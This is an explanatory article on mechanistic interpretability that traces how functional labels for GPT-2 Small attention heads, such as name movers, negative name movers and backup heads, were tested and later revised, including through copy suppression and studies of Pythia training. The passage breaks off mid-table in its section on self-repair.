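# Functional labels for transformer components that later work revised

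## How a component gets a functional label

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. Training produces a large set of numerical weights, with no indication of what any part of the network is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, therefore name components after what they seem to do. These names, such as "name mover head", "induction head" and "knowledge neuron", are functional labels. Later work has revised many of them, usually because of limits in what the original experiments could show.

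### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. Much of the research on labels uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

At each token position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all the layer outputs so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, the raw scores for each candidate next token, and the model turns these into probabilities. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda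 and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

Each layer adds to the stream in two stages. Its attention heads copy information between token positions, then its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Elhage and colleagues say they had much less success understanding MLP layers than heads.

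Researchers refer to heads by number: head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the output of a head at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The matrix W_V turns it into a value vector, and W_O maps that vector back into the space of the stream. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. The weights from position i are between 0 and 1, sum to 1, and are zero for later positions. So if a head at the end of a sentence has a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it applies W_O W_V to the stream at each name, then adds 0.9 times the result for "Mary" plus 0.1 times the result for "John".

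The attention weights come from another pair of matrices. W_Q turns the stream at position i into a query vector, W_K turns the stream at position j into a key vector, and the dot product of the two gives a score. A softmax function converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The query and key weights make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the value and output weights make up the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. The two circuits can be studied separately because, if all the attention weights from one run are held fixed in another, a head's output is a linear function of the stream it reads. A label such as "name mover" combines two claims, that the head attends to names and that it copies what it attends to, and either can be true without the other.

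### The indirect object task

That label comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random first names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

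Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. (A difference of 3.5 makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.) The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a person's name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives but warn that it also rises when the wrong name's logit falls. An experiment that damages a model that already favours the wrong name can therefore look like a recovery.

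### Five kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to get is an attention map, a table of a head's attention weights on some text. At the last token, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three later labelled name movers, give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. The map shows which position a head takes information from, but not what that information is. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the interpretability code library TransformerLens, gives the example of a full stop, where the residual stream may hold a summary of the whole sentence. A head that attends there may move that summary and have nothing to do with punctuation.

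An attention map also does not show that the rest of the model depends on what the head moves. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced all four to attend only to "window". If these heads determined the subject for the whole model, "dusty" should then have become a more likely next word than "amused". The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that the model continues as if "woman" were the only noun and 0 means that it continues as if "window" were. The change affected the model's predictions, but they stayed closer to those for the true subject. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between attention and influence in a transformer for tables of numbers. It compares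 two heads in the same layer whose attention is about equally concentrated, and only one of them matters much when removed.

Direct effect is what a component's output does to the logits without passing through later components. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so applying the unembedding to one head's output alone shows how far that head raises or lowers each token's logit. This technique, called direct logit attribution, treats the normalisation step before the unembedding as a fixed scaling. In a TransformerLens analysis of eight IOI sentences, heads 9.6 and 9.9 make large positive contributions, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 make large negative ones. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the two halves of their "name mover" label were related, and found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a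 correlation above 0.81.

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so a head that works by influencing other heads scores near zero. It can also give a high score to a head whose output is mostly erased by later heads. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head, 0.2, in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write roughly the reverse of its output and together erase about 90% of it. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution assigns head 0.2 a sizeable share of the model's preference for "bottom". But when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it could not have come from anything in the prompt. This is one head in one small model, and the researchers do not claim to know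 how common the pattern is.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how much worse the model performs. The crude version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, later layers may rely on the component's usual output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset. They averaged over sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names, so the average keeps the grammar of the sentence and even the fact that a head is outputting a name, but loses which name it is and the fact that one of the names occurs twice. A large drop in performance then shows that the model needed something that varied in the component's output, but not what it needed. A small drop is even harder to interpret. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only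 5%, because other heads took over.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on a second prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one, and observes the output. Choosing the prompts gives the experimenter control over what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the clean prompt into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so an experimenter who runs only the first test will miss both. If the job takes both heads together, restoring only one changes nothing.

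A patching result also applies only to the contrast between the chosen prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will pick out components that handle the difference between the two politicians, but not those that register that the answer should be a country, since this is the same in both prompts.

Path patching intervenes only on chosen connections, so it can show how components connect as well as which ones matter, which ordinary patching already shows. To measure how a sending head affects a receiving one, Wang and colleagues ran the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart and stored all activations. They then reran the IOI sentence with the sender's output taken from the counterpart and every other head frozen at its stored output, and recorded the input the receiver would have gotten. In a final run, they replaced only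 the receiver's input with this recorded value and measured the logit difference, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. When the receiver is the final residual stream, this measures a direct effect, but a slightly broader one than direct logit attribution measures, because the signal can pass through later MLP layers.

All these interventions put the model into states that it might never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r, a patched point that takes its horizontal coordinate from one point on the rim and its vertical coordinate from another can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They measured departures from natural activations for three common methods in real models. In artificial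 examples, they showed that an unnatural state can activate a pathway that normal inputs do not, while the output still appears to confirm the hypothesis being tested. They do not claim that published results suffer from this, and some departures are harmless because they do not affect what later layers compute.

Weight analysis examines what a head's matrices would do regardless of the sentence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at 1,000 name tokens just after the first MLP layer, applied the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Elhage and colleagues use a more general test, based on eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit, traced from input token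 to output logit, means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. They consider the test strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

Good results from analyzing a head's OV weights support a label beyond the sentences of one experiment, which is hard to do with the other methods. But the OV weights alone are not enough to tell whether the head attends to the relevant tokens in ordinary text, or whether another head cancels its output.

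For a whole circuit, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples outside the original set. The name movers alone would fail the ablation test even though their label is among the best supported, so the standard suits circuits better than single heads.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

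Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on. At each step, they looked at attention maps and ran further tests before choosing a name. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the original account | Path that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the correct name and raise its logit | To the logits; patching lowers the logit difference |
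| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits | To the logits; patching raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring information about the repeated name (S, for subject) to the last token, so that name movers attend to it less | To the queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second mention of a name, attend to the first and signal the repetition | To the values of the S-inhibition heads (for 0.10, the keys) |
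| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second mention, attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition | To the values of the S-inhibition heads (for 5.8 and 5.9, the keys) |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it, where induction heads can match it | To the keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move names to the output once the name movers are gone | To the logits, after ablation of the name movers |

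The model detects the repetition at the second "John", even though it needs the answer at the last token. One reason, according to TransformerLens, is that it is hard to count the Johns from the last token. A head there that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two Johns writes much the same output as one that gives 0.6 to a single John. At the second "John", a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token.

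The circuit's 26 heads, each at its own token positions, keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. The circuit did less well on a harsher test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and searched for removals that would make the two behave differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also left the MLP layers out of their analysis, although the model fails at the task without the ones after the first.

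The evidence for the labels is very uneven. Attention maps, path patching and OV weights all support the name mover label. The negative name movers pass the reverse of the copying test, but the only explanation given for why they exist was speculation that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time to analyze the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads. They add that induction heads were named for finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting the token that followed it, whereas in this circuit their output marks a position. The backup class is the most loosely defined. Its eight members are the heads outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the ablation, and only four closely resemble name movers.

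### Four ways to revise a label

Later findings can change a label in four ways.

- To widen it is to find that the component does what the label describes and more of the same kind, as when later work explained the negative name movers through copy suppression, which covers other tokens besides names.
- To split it is to find several distinct jobs under one name. *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposes the QK weights of name mover 9.6 and reports several separate functions, one of which distinguishes entities from verbs. A whole class can split too: *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the function vector heads, whose average output makes a model perform a task when inserted elsewhere, into "writers" and "cancellers".
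- To replace it is to find that the component matters but does a different job from the one in its name.
- To reject it is to find that the component does not play the role at all. Anyone who had named head 0.2 in the four-layer model after the word "bottom", on the strength of its direct effect, would have had to take the name back.

Whether a label remains accurate depends on how much it claimed. The four heads that Timkey and Linzen tested attend from verbs to subjects, so "subject-verb head" accurately describes their attention. As a claim about how GPT-2 Small identifies the subject, the label is doubtful but not yet rejected, because on one of two measures, redirecting these heads changed the model's predictions more than redirecting random ones did.

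## Negative name mover heads, re-explained as copy suppression

### Two heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, make GPT-2 Small worse at the indirect object task. At the end of the sentence about Mary and John, both heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues repeated their copying test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the attended name was among the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

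"Negative name mover" was a fair description of this behaviour, but it left open why training would produce heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads help the model hedge. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 10% cuts the loss by 2.3, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it by only 0.1. A model can therefore lower its overall loss by being less confident when it is right, if that also prevents a few confident mistakes.

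Wang and colleagues noticed that the two heads also lower the logit of the correct next token on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeats the first. This suggested that the heads do something outside the naming task.

### Why the task made the heads look harmful

All 15 templates in the indirect object dataset end with a name that has already occurred in the sentence, so the right answer is always a copy of an earlier word. A head that lowers every copied prediction will hurt the model's performance on all of these sentences, even if copying is often a mistake in other text. Such a head would help when the model is about to repeat a word wrongly, but the dataset has no sentences like that, and sampling more from the same templates would not have added any. The repeated random tokens have the same problem, since the right next token in the second half is always a copy from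 the first.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text instead. They concluded that its main role is to lower the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict and that appears in the context. They call this copy suppression, and it has three steps. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Prior copying: earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", because "love" has just occurred.
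2. Attention: at "and", head 10.7 picks up this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to "love".
3. Suppression: the head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Other tokens gain probability as a result, including the correct one, "war".

The indirect object task fits the same description. The name movers predict "Mary", head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because of that prediction, and it lowers the logit of "Mary", though not by enough to change the model's answer. McDougall and colleagues tested the link between the first two steps by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Both heads then attended about equally to the two names, with an average difference in attention weight of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. This suggests that the negative heads attend to "Mary" because the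 name movers predict it, rather than identifying the correct name independently.

The new label widens the old one from names to any token and adds the condition that the head should act only when something earlier in the model has predicted that token.

### Evidence from ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues used text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated head 10.7 and looked for the tokens where this raised the model's loss the most, since those are where the head helps most. They drew their sample from the top 5% of cases, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit.

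They counted a case as copy suppression if it passed three tests, one for each step. The first test used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see what the model would predict at that point. The ten strongest predictions at the input to head 10.7 had to include a token from the context. That token also had to be one of the two that the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% passed all three tests.

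In one example, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After the second "Adobe", the model tended to predict "Adobe" again, and head 10.7 lowered that prediction in favour of "passwords". In another, the head stopped the model from predicting a second "cocaine" after "cocaine and", where the text continued with "alcohol".

The sample covers the cases where the head is most useful, which account for half of its benefit. It leaves out the other half and the many cases where the head does harm. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on. This is weaker evidence against the head than it may seem, because most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. On average, the head helps slightly. Removing its direct effect raises the loss by about 0.010,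 from about 3.03, and removing its effect through later components raises it by about 0.002.

### Evidence from the weights

The other two tests use only the head's matrices, without any text. The test of the OV circuit covers the third step, suppression. It assumes that head 10.7 attends to a single token and that the residual stream there holds information about that token only, then measures how the head changes the logit of each token in the vocabulary.

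To represent the attended token, McDougall and colleagues used the output of the first MLP layer instead of the raw embedding with which the residual stream starts. In GPT-2 Small, later layers seem to rely on this output to tell which token they are reading. Deleting the raw embedding from the stream just after the first MLP layer even improved the model's loss very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. In symbols, the OV test examines the matrix

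W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E holds the embeddings, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U is the unembedding. Each column gives the logits that the head adds when it attends to one token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that same token's logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so by chance this would happen about 0.02% of the time. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry was in the lowest 5%.

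The prediction from the weights also held on real text. In 78.24% of cases where head 10.7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The exceptions in the vocabulary are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

The QK test covers the second step. The query is the unembedding vector of one token, as if the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token. The keys are the first-MLP outputs for every token in the vocabulary. If the head attends to the token that the model is predicting, each token's query should match that token's own key better than any other. This held for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

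A head could also pass this test by attending to tokens similar to the current one, regardless of what the model predicts. GPT-2 Small embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so the vector for predicting "love" is closely related to the vector for "love" as an input. As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with the first-MLP output for the same token, which represents the token as an input, not a prediction. The match with the token's own key became much worse, so head 10.7 responds to predicted tokens in particular. By contrast, duplicate token heads, which do attend to copies of the current token, match better with the control query.

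### How much of the head copy suppression explains

Neither weight test measures how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression. To estimate this, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression, then measured how much of its effect remained. The ablation has two parts, and both act on the vectors that the head moves from each token it attends to.

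- The OV half keeps only the part of each vector that lowers the logit of the token it came from. For the vector from "love", this is the part that lowers "love".
- The QK half keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the model, according to the logit lens, most strongly predicts as the next token. It replaces the others with their averages.

They compared this with a baseline that mean-ablates the head's direct effect completely. For each ablation, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal prediction and its prediction under the ablation. If p is the normal probability of a token and q its probability after the ablation, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero if the ablation changes nothing. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

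1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average divergence under the copy suppression-preserving ablation, and D_MA is the average divergence under complete mean ablation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the normal model gives "war" a probability of 0.50, "love" 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.30. Without head 10.7, "love" rises to 0.40, "war" falls to 0.35 and the rest fall to 0.25. If the head keeps only its copy suppression, the probabilities are 0.46 for "war", 0.25 for "love" and 0.29 for the rest. The divergence from the normal model is 0.094 when the head is completely ablated and 0.007 when only copy suppression is kept, so copy suppression explains 1 − 0.007/0.094, or about 92%, of the head's effect on this prompt.

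Because the formula averages the divergences before dividing, prompts where the head has a larger effect count more. On a second invented prompt, complete ablation gives a divergence of only 0.006 and the partial ablation gives 0.004, so copy suppression explains 33% of the head's effect there. The average of the two prompts' percentages would be 63%, but the formula gives 89%.

On OpenWebText, the OV and QK halves together preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. The OV half alone preserved 81.1%, and the QK half alone 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the prediction most, the two together preserved 88.1%.

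### What the 76.9% leaves out

The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. This omits little because the direct effect accounts for most of the head's benefit, and up to half of the indirect benefit passes through the other negative head, 11.10.

The choice of KL divergence matters more. KL divergence barely changes when the logit of a token shifts but the token remains very unlikely, yet the same shift can change the loss a lot if that token is the correct one. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the loss. Copy suppression explained 82% of the net change in loss, in which the head's helpful and harmful effects offset each other, but only 45% of the absolute change, which counts both. By the absolute measure, most of the head's effect on the loss for individual tokens is either something other than copy suppression or copy suppression that the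 ablation fails to preserve.

The baseline is also high. The researchers ran the same ablation on every head in the last three layers, in one version that kept only suppression and another that also kept increases in the logits. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many heads that nobody regards as copy suppressors scored above 50%, which makes its 76.9% much less striking than it would be if the baseline were zero.

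The most serious weakness is in the evidence for the second step, attention. The QK half of the ablation removes the part of the head's output that comes from tokens the model does not strongly predict, but it keeps the attention weights from the normal run for the remaining tokens. The 95.2% result therefore shows that the head's output comes almost entirely from strongly predicted tokens, but not that the prediction determines how much attention those tokens get.

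McDougall and colleagues examined this with a stricter ablation. They recalculated the head's attention to each token using only the component of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector, and left the OV circuit unchanged. This preserved 25% of the effect. The worst failures often involved proper nouns, so they let related words count towards the prediction and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The ablation then preserved 61% of the effect on text they had not used for the fitting, but it depended on around 100,000 fitted numbers.

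| What the ablation keeps of head 10.7 | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Only suppression of the attended token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only output from strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions together | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions together | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the prediction alone | KL divergence | 25% |
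| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

The idealised inputs of the QK test are part of the problem. In the cases where the head helps most, it gave the tokens it attended to an average weight of 0.21, and replacing such a token's key with the idealised version typically lowered its weight by 0.09. Reducing the query to the unembedding vector also greatly reduced attention in many cases. Even in the indirect object task, the head's preference for the correct name depends slightly more on the rest of what the name movers write than on the part that directly raises the name's logit. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the rest represents, but they argue that it is unlikely to belong to a separate job, because the cases that depend on it are largely the same ones that depend on the prediction.

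They say the stricter ablation clearly shows that the head has other important functions, but they also suspect that the ablation's worst failures are instances of copy suppression that their approximation misses. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. In 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word. Missed copy suppression seems a plausible explanation for those 39, but they make up less than 1% of the cases tested.

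There is good evidence that the head often suppresses tokens related to the attended token more than the attended token itself. After "prisons" it suppresses "prison", and after "Wrap", "wrapping". In 42% of the cases with substantial attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a different form of the same word or shared its root. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name, but they kept the shorter one.

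### From a description of one head to a motif

In 2024, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues published a revised version of their 2023 paper, *Copy Suppression*, at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models. The subject of the subtitle changed from comprehensively understanding "an attention head" to comprehensively understanding "a motif in language model attention heads". The abstract had begun with a single head that has one main role across all of the training text. It now begins with an algorithm that various heads might carry out, and uses head 10.7 as the main example.

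The new wording is safer. A motif can be real even if no head does only that, so evidence that head 10.7 also does other things no longer counts against the label. But both versions make the same claim about the head, that copy suppression is at least 76.9% of its role. "At least" would be right if the ablation preserved only copy suppression, but it may preserve more, because it keeps the head's normal attention weights whatever their cause.

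Most of the detailed evidence also concerns head 10.7 alone. The evidence for head 11.10 is mainly its behaviour in the indirect object task and that it takes over some of the suppression when head 10.7 is removed.

### Anti-induction heads and other models

The copy suppression label also came to cover a second, older one. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported heads in large models that do the reverse of induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, these heads lower the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

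Copy suppression explains why some heads seem to recognise a repeated pattern and oppose it, without a separate mechanism. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. Induction heads recognise the pattern and predict "B". A copy suppression head responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "B" and lowering the logit for "B", so it doesn't need to recognise the pattern itself.

To test this, the researchers scored heads from several families of models on how far they lower the logit of the right token in repeated random sequences, and how far they lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task. Among heads that scored above zero on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score on each in GPT-2 Small. This is good evidence that the two behaviours have a common cause, but weaker evidence that the cause is copy suppression,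 because the scores measure only a head's effect on the logits, not why it attends where it does.

McDougall and colleagues also found some evidence about attention in GPT-2 Medium. They ran the QK test on all its heads, and the two that stood out most were among the three that most strongly oppose the correct name in the indirect object task. They found copy suppression heads in Pythia too, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The effect is weaker there, but it appears in models with as many as 6 billion parameters. Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so neither shared matrices nor dropout is necessary for such heads to form.

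The 2024 version adds Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On ordinary text, both have heads that suppress copied predictions, but each head has a much smaller effect than in the smaller models. McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. They also found heads that suppress copies in ordinary text but do not oppose induction. In the indirect object task, the heads no longer divide into those that support the correct name and those that oppose it.

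They say they do not understand the mechanism in any of these larger models. In GPT-2 Small, "copy suppression" describes a mechanism they have tested step by step, although their explanation of the attention step remains incomplete. In other models, the term mostly describes an effect on the logits.

### Why such heads might form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces negative heads, and call all three speculative.

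One explanation for these heads, a version of the hedging idea, is that they reduce the model's overconfidence. Head 10.7 spreads the model's predictions over more tokens, while most heads concentrate them, and it lowers a measure of how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. But any head that lowers strong predictions is likely to have these effects, so they do not show that the head exists to reduce overconfidence.

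A second theory is that negative heads correct excessive copying by earlier heads. Most words become more likely to occur again once they have occurred, so early heads learn to copy them crudely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, crude copying would predict "love" again. The theory would also explain why head 10.7 does not suppress function words. One occurrence of "of" barely changes the chance of another, so early heads would not learn to copy it. The other two theories can also explain this exception, because function words have shorter unembedding vectors and may therefore be predicted less strongly.

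The third theory is that negative heads correct a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. With a shared matrix, the token at the current position automatically raises its own logit as the next token, and a negative head could cancel this. The strongest negative heads do occur in models with a shared matrix, but the theory cannot explain the ones in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

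The reason a head formed may also differ from what it does in the finished model. For instance, a head could have started suppressing related words after it formed. McDougall and colleagues therefore proposed looking at models partway through training to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying.

### Copying and suppression during training

Dahiya and Blondin have since followed the indirect object task through the training of Pythia models, which each have 154 saved checkpoints (*Copying Before Suppression*, 2026). Early in training, the models preferred the wrong name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher logit in only 31.7% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. It recovered soon afterwards. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so the problem could not be seen from the loss alone. The dip also occurred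 in nine other training runs of the same model and with new names and sentences. The preference was modest in absolute terms, since the model's most likely next token at that point was neither name in about 99% of sentences.

Copying is at least part of the cause. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose removal helped the correct name, then tested them on separate sentences. The official 160M model had 21 such heads out of 144. Replacing their output at the last token with an average from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. To test whether these heads copy, they changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, taking it instead from a sentence with a different name in that position. The logit of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads do copy whichever name they read.

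To explain the recovery, they ablated every head in turn at the end of training and chose, for each model size, the one whose removal lowered the logit difference most. All three chosen heads attend from the last token to the second mention of the repeated name and lower that name's logit. They hardly do this when accuracy is at its low point. In the 160M model, the head's attention weight on the second mention was below 0.01 at step 2,000 and 0.85 at step 3,000.

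Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's query, key, value and output parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. This made all three models prefer the correct name and recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
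| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Head chosen at the end of training | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same after the transplant | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Ablating the chosen head in the finished 160M model cuts the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still gives the correct name the higher logit in 78% of sentences, so this head accounts for only part of the recovery.

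The second theory of negative heads would predict roughly this order, in which copying develops first and suppression develops later to correct it. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why the order occurs. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is a copied name to suppress, but that the order may also come from the training data.

It is also doubtful whether their result concerns copy suppression heads. Dahiya and Blondin chose the three Pythia heads, which they call suppressing heads, because ablating them hurts the model's performance on the task. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small would have failed that criterion, since removing their direct effect helps. The GPT-2 heads also attend to the correct name and lower its logit, whereas the Pythia heads attend to the repeated name. That attention pattern resembles the S-inhibition heads of the original circuit more,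 although the Pythia heads also lower the repeated name's logit directly.

Head 8.9 could still be a copy suppression head. If the layers before it still predict the repeated name in the finished model, a copy suppression head would attend to that name and lower it, just as head 8.9 does. But the attention weights, direct effects, ablations and transplants would look the same for a head that attends to any repeated name, whether or not the model is predicting it. To tell the two apart, one could run the QK test on head 8.9, or remove the copying heads before it and see whether its attention to the repeated name falls.

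## Backup heads and self-repair

### A label that depends on an ablation

The label "backup name mover" describes what eight heads in GPT-2 Small do after an experimenter has ablated other heads, whereas "name mover" and "copy suppression" describe what heads do in the intact model. Most classes in the naming circuit have several members, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. When the logit difference barely fell, they repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated and found eight other heads above a threshold they call arbitrary.

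Four of the backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while head 11.2 favours the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The paper is inconsistent about head 9.7, which copies the repeated name according to the main text but lowers that name's logit according to the appendix. Only lowering the logit would help with the task.

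Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, do not fit the word "backup", which implies that a head waits in reserve and takes over when another fails. Both are in layer 9, while the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. All the heads in a layer work in parallel from the same residual stream, so removing the name movers cannot change what these two heads write. It can only change how later steps use their output.

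It is unclear why training would produce the other six backup heads, since nobody removes heads when the model is in normal use. Wang and colleagues doubted that training would favour perfectly redundant components, and noted that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a narrow part of what a model was trained on.

### Two ways to compensate

Self-repair is the general term for later components compensating for the removal of an earlier one within the same forward pass. In the naming task, the backup heads account for only part of it. The negative name movers also suppress the correct name less once the name movers are removed, and head 10.7 starts to promote it slightly.

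McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head compensates. They plotted the head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, against its contribution afterwards, y. A head on the line y = x has not changed, and the further a head lies above the line, the more it compensates. The share of self-repair due to component c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers the components downstream of the name movers. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this works.

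| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Backup heads removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
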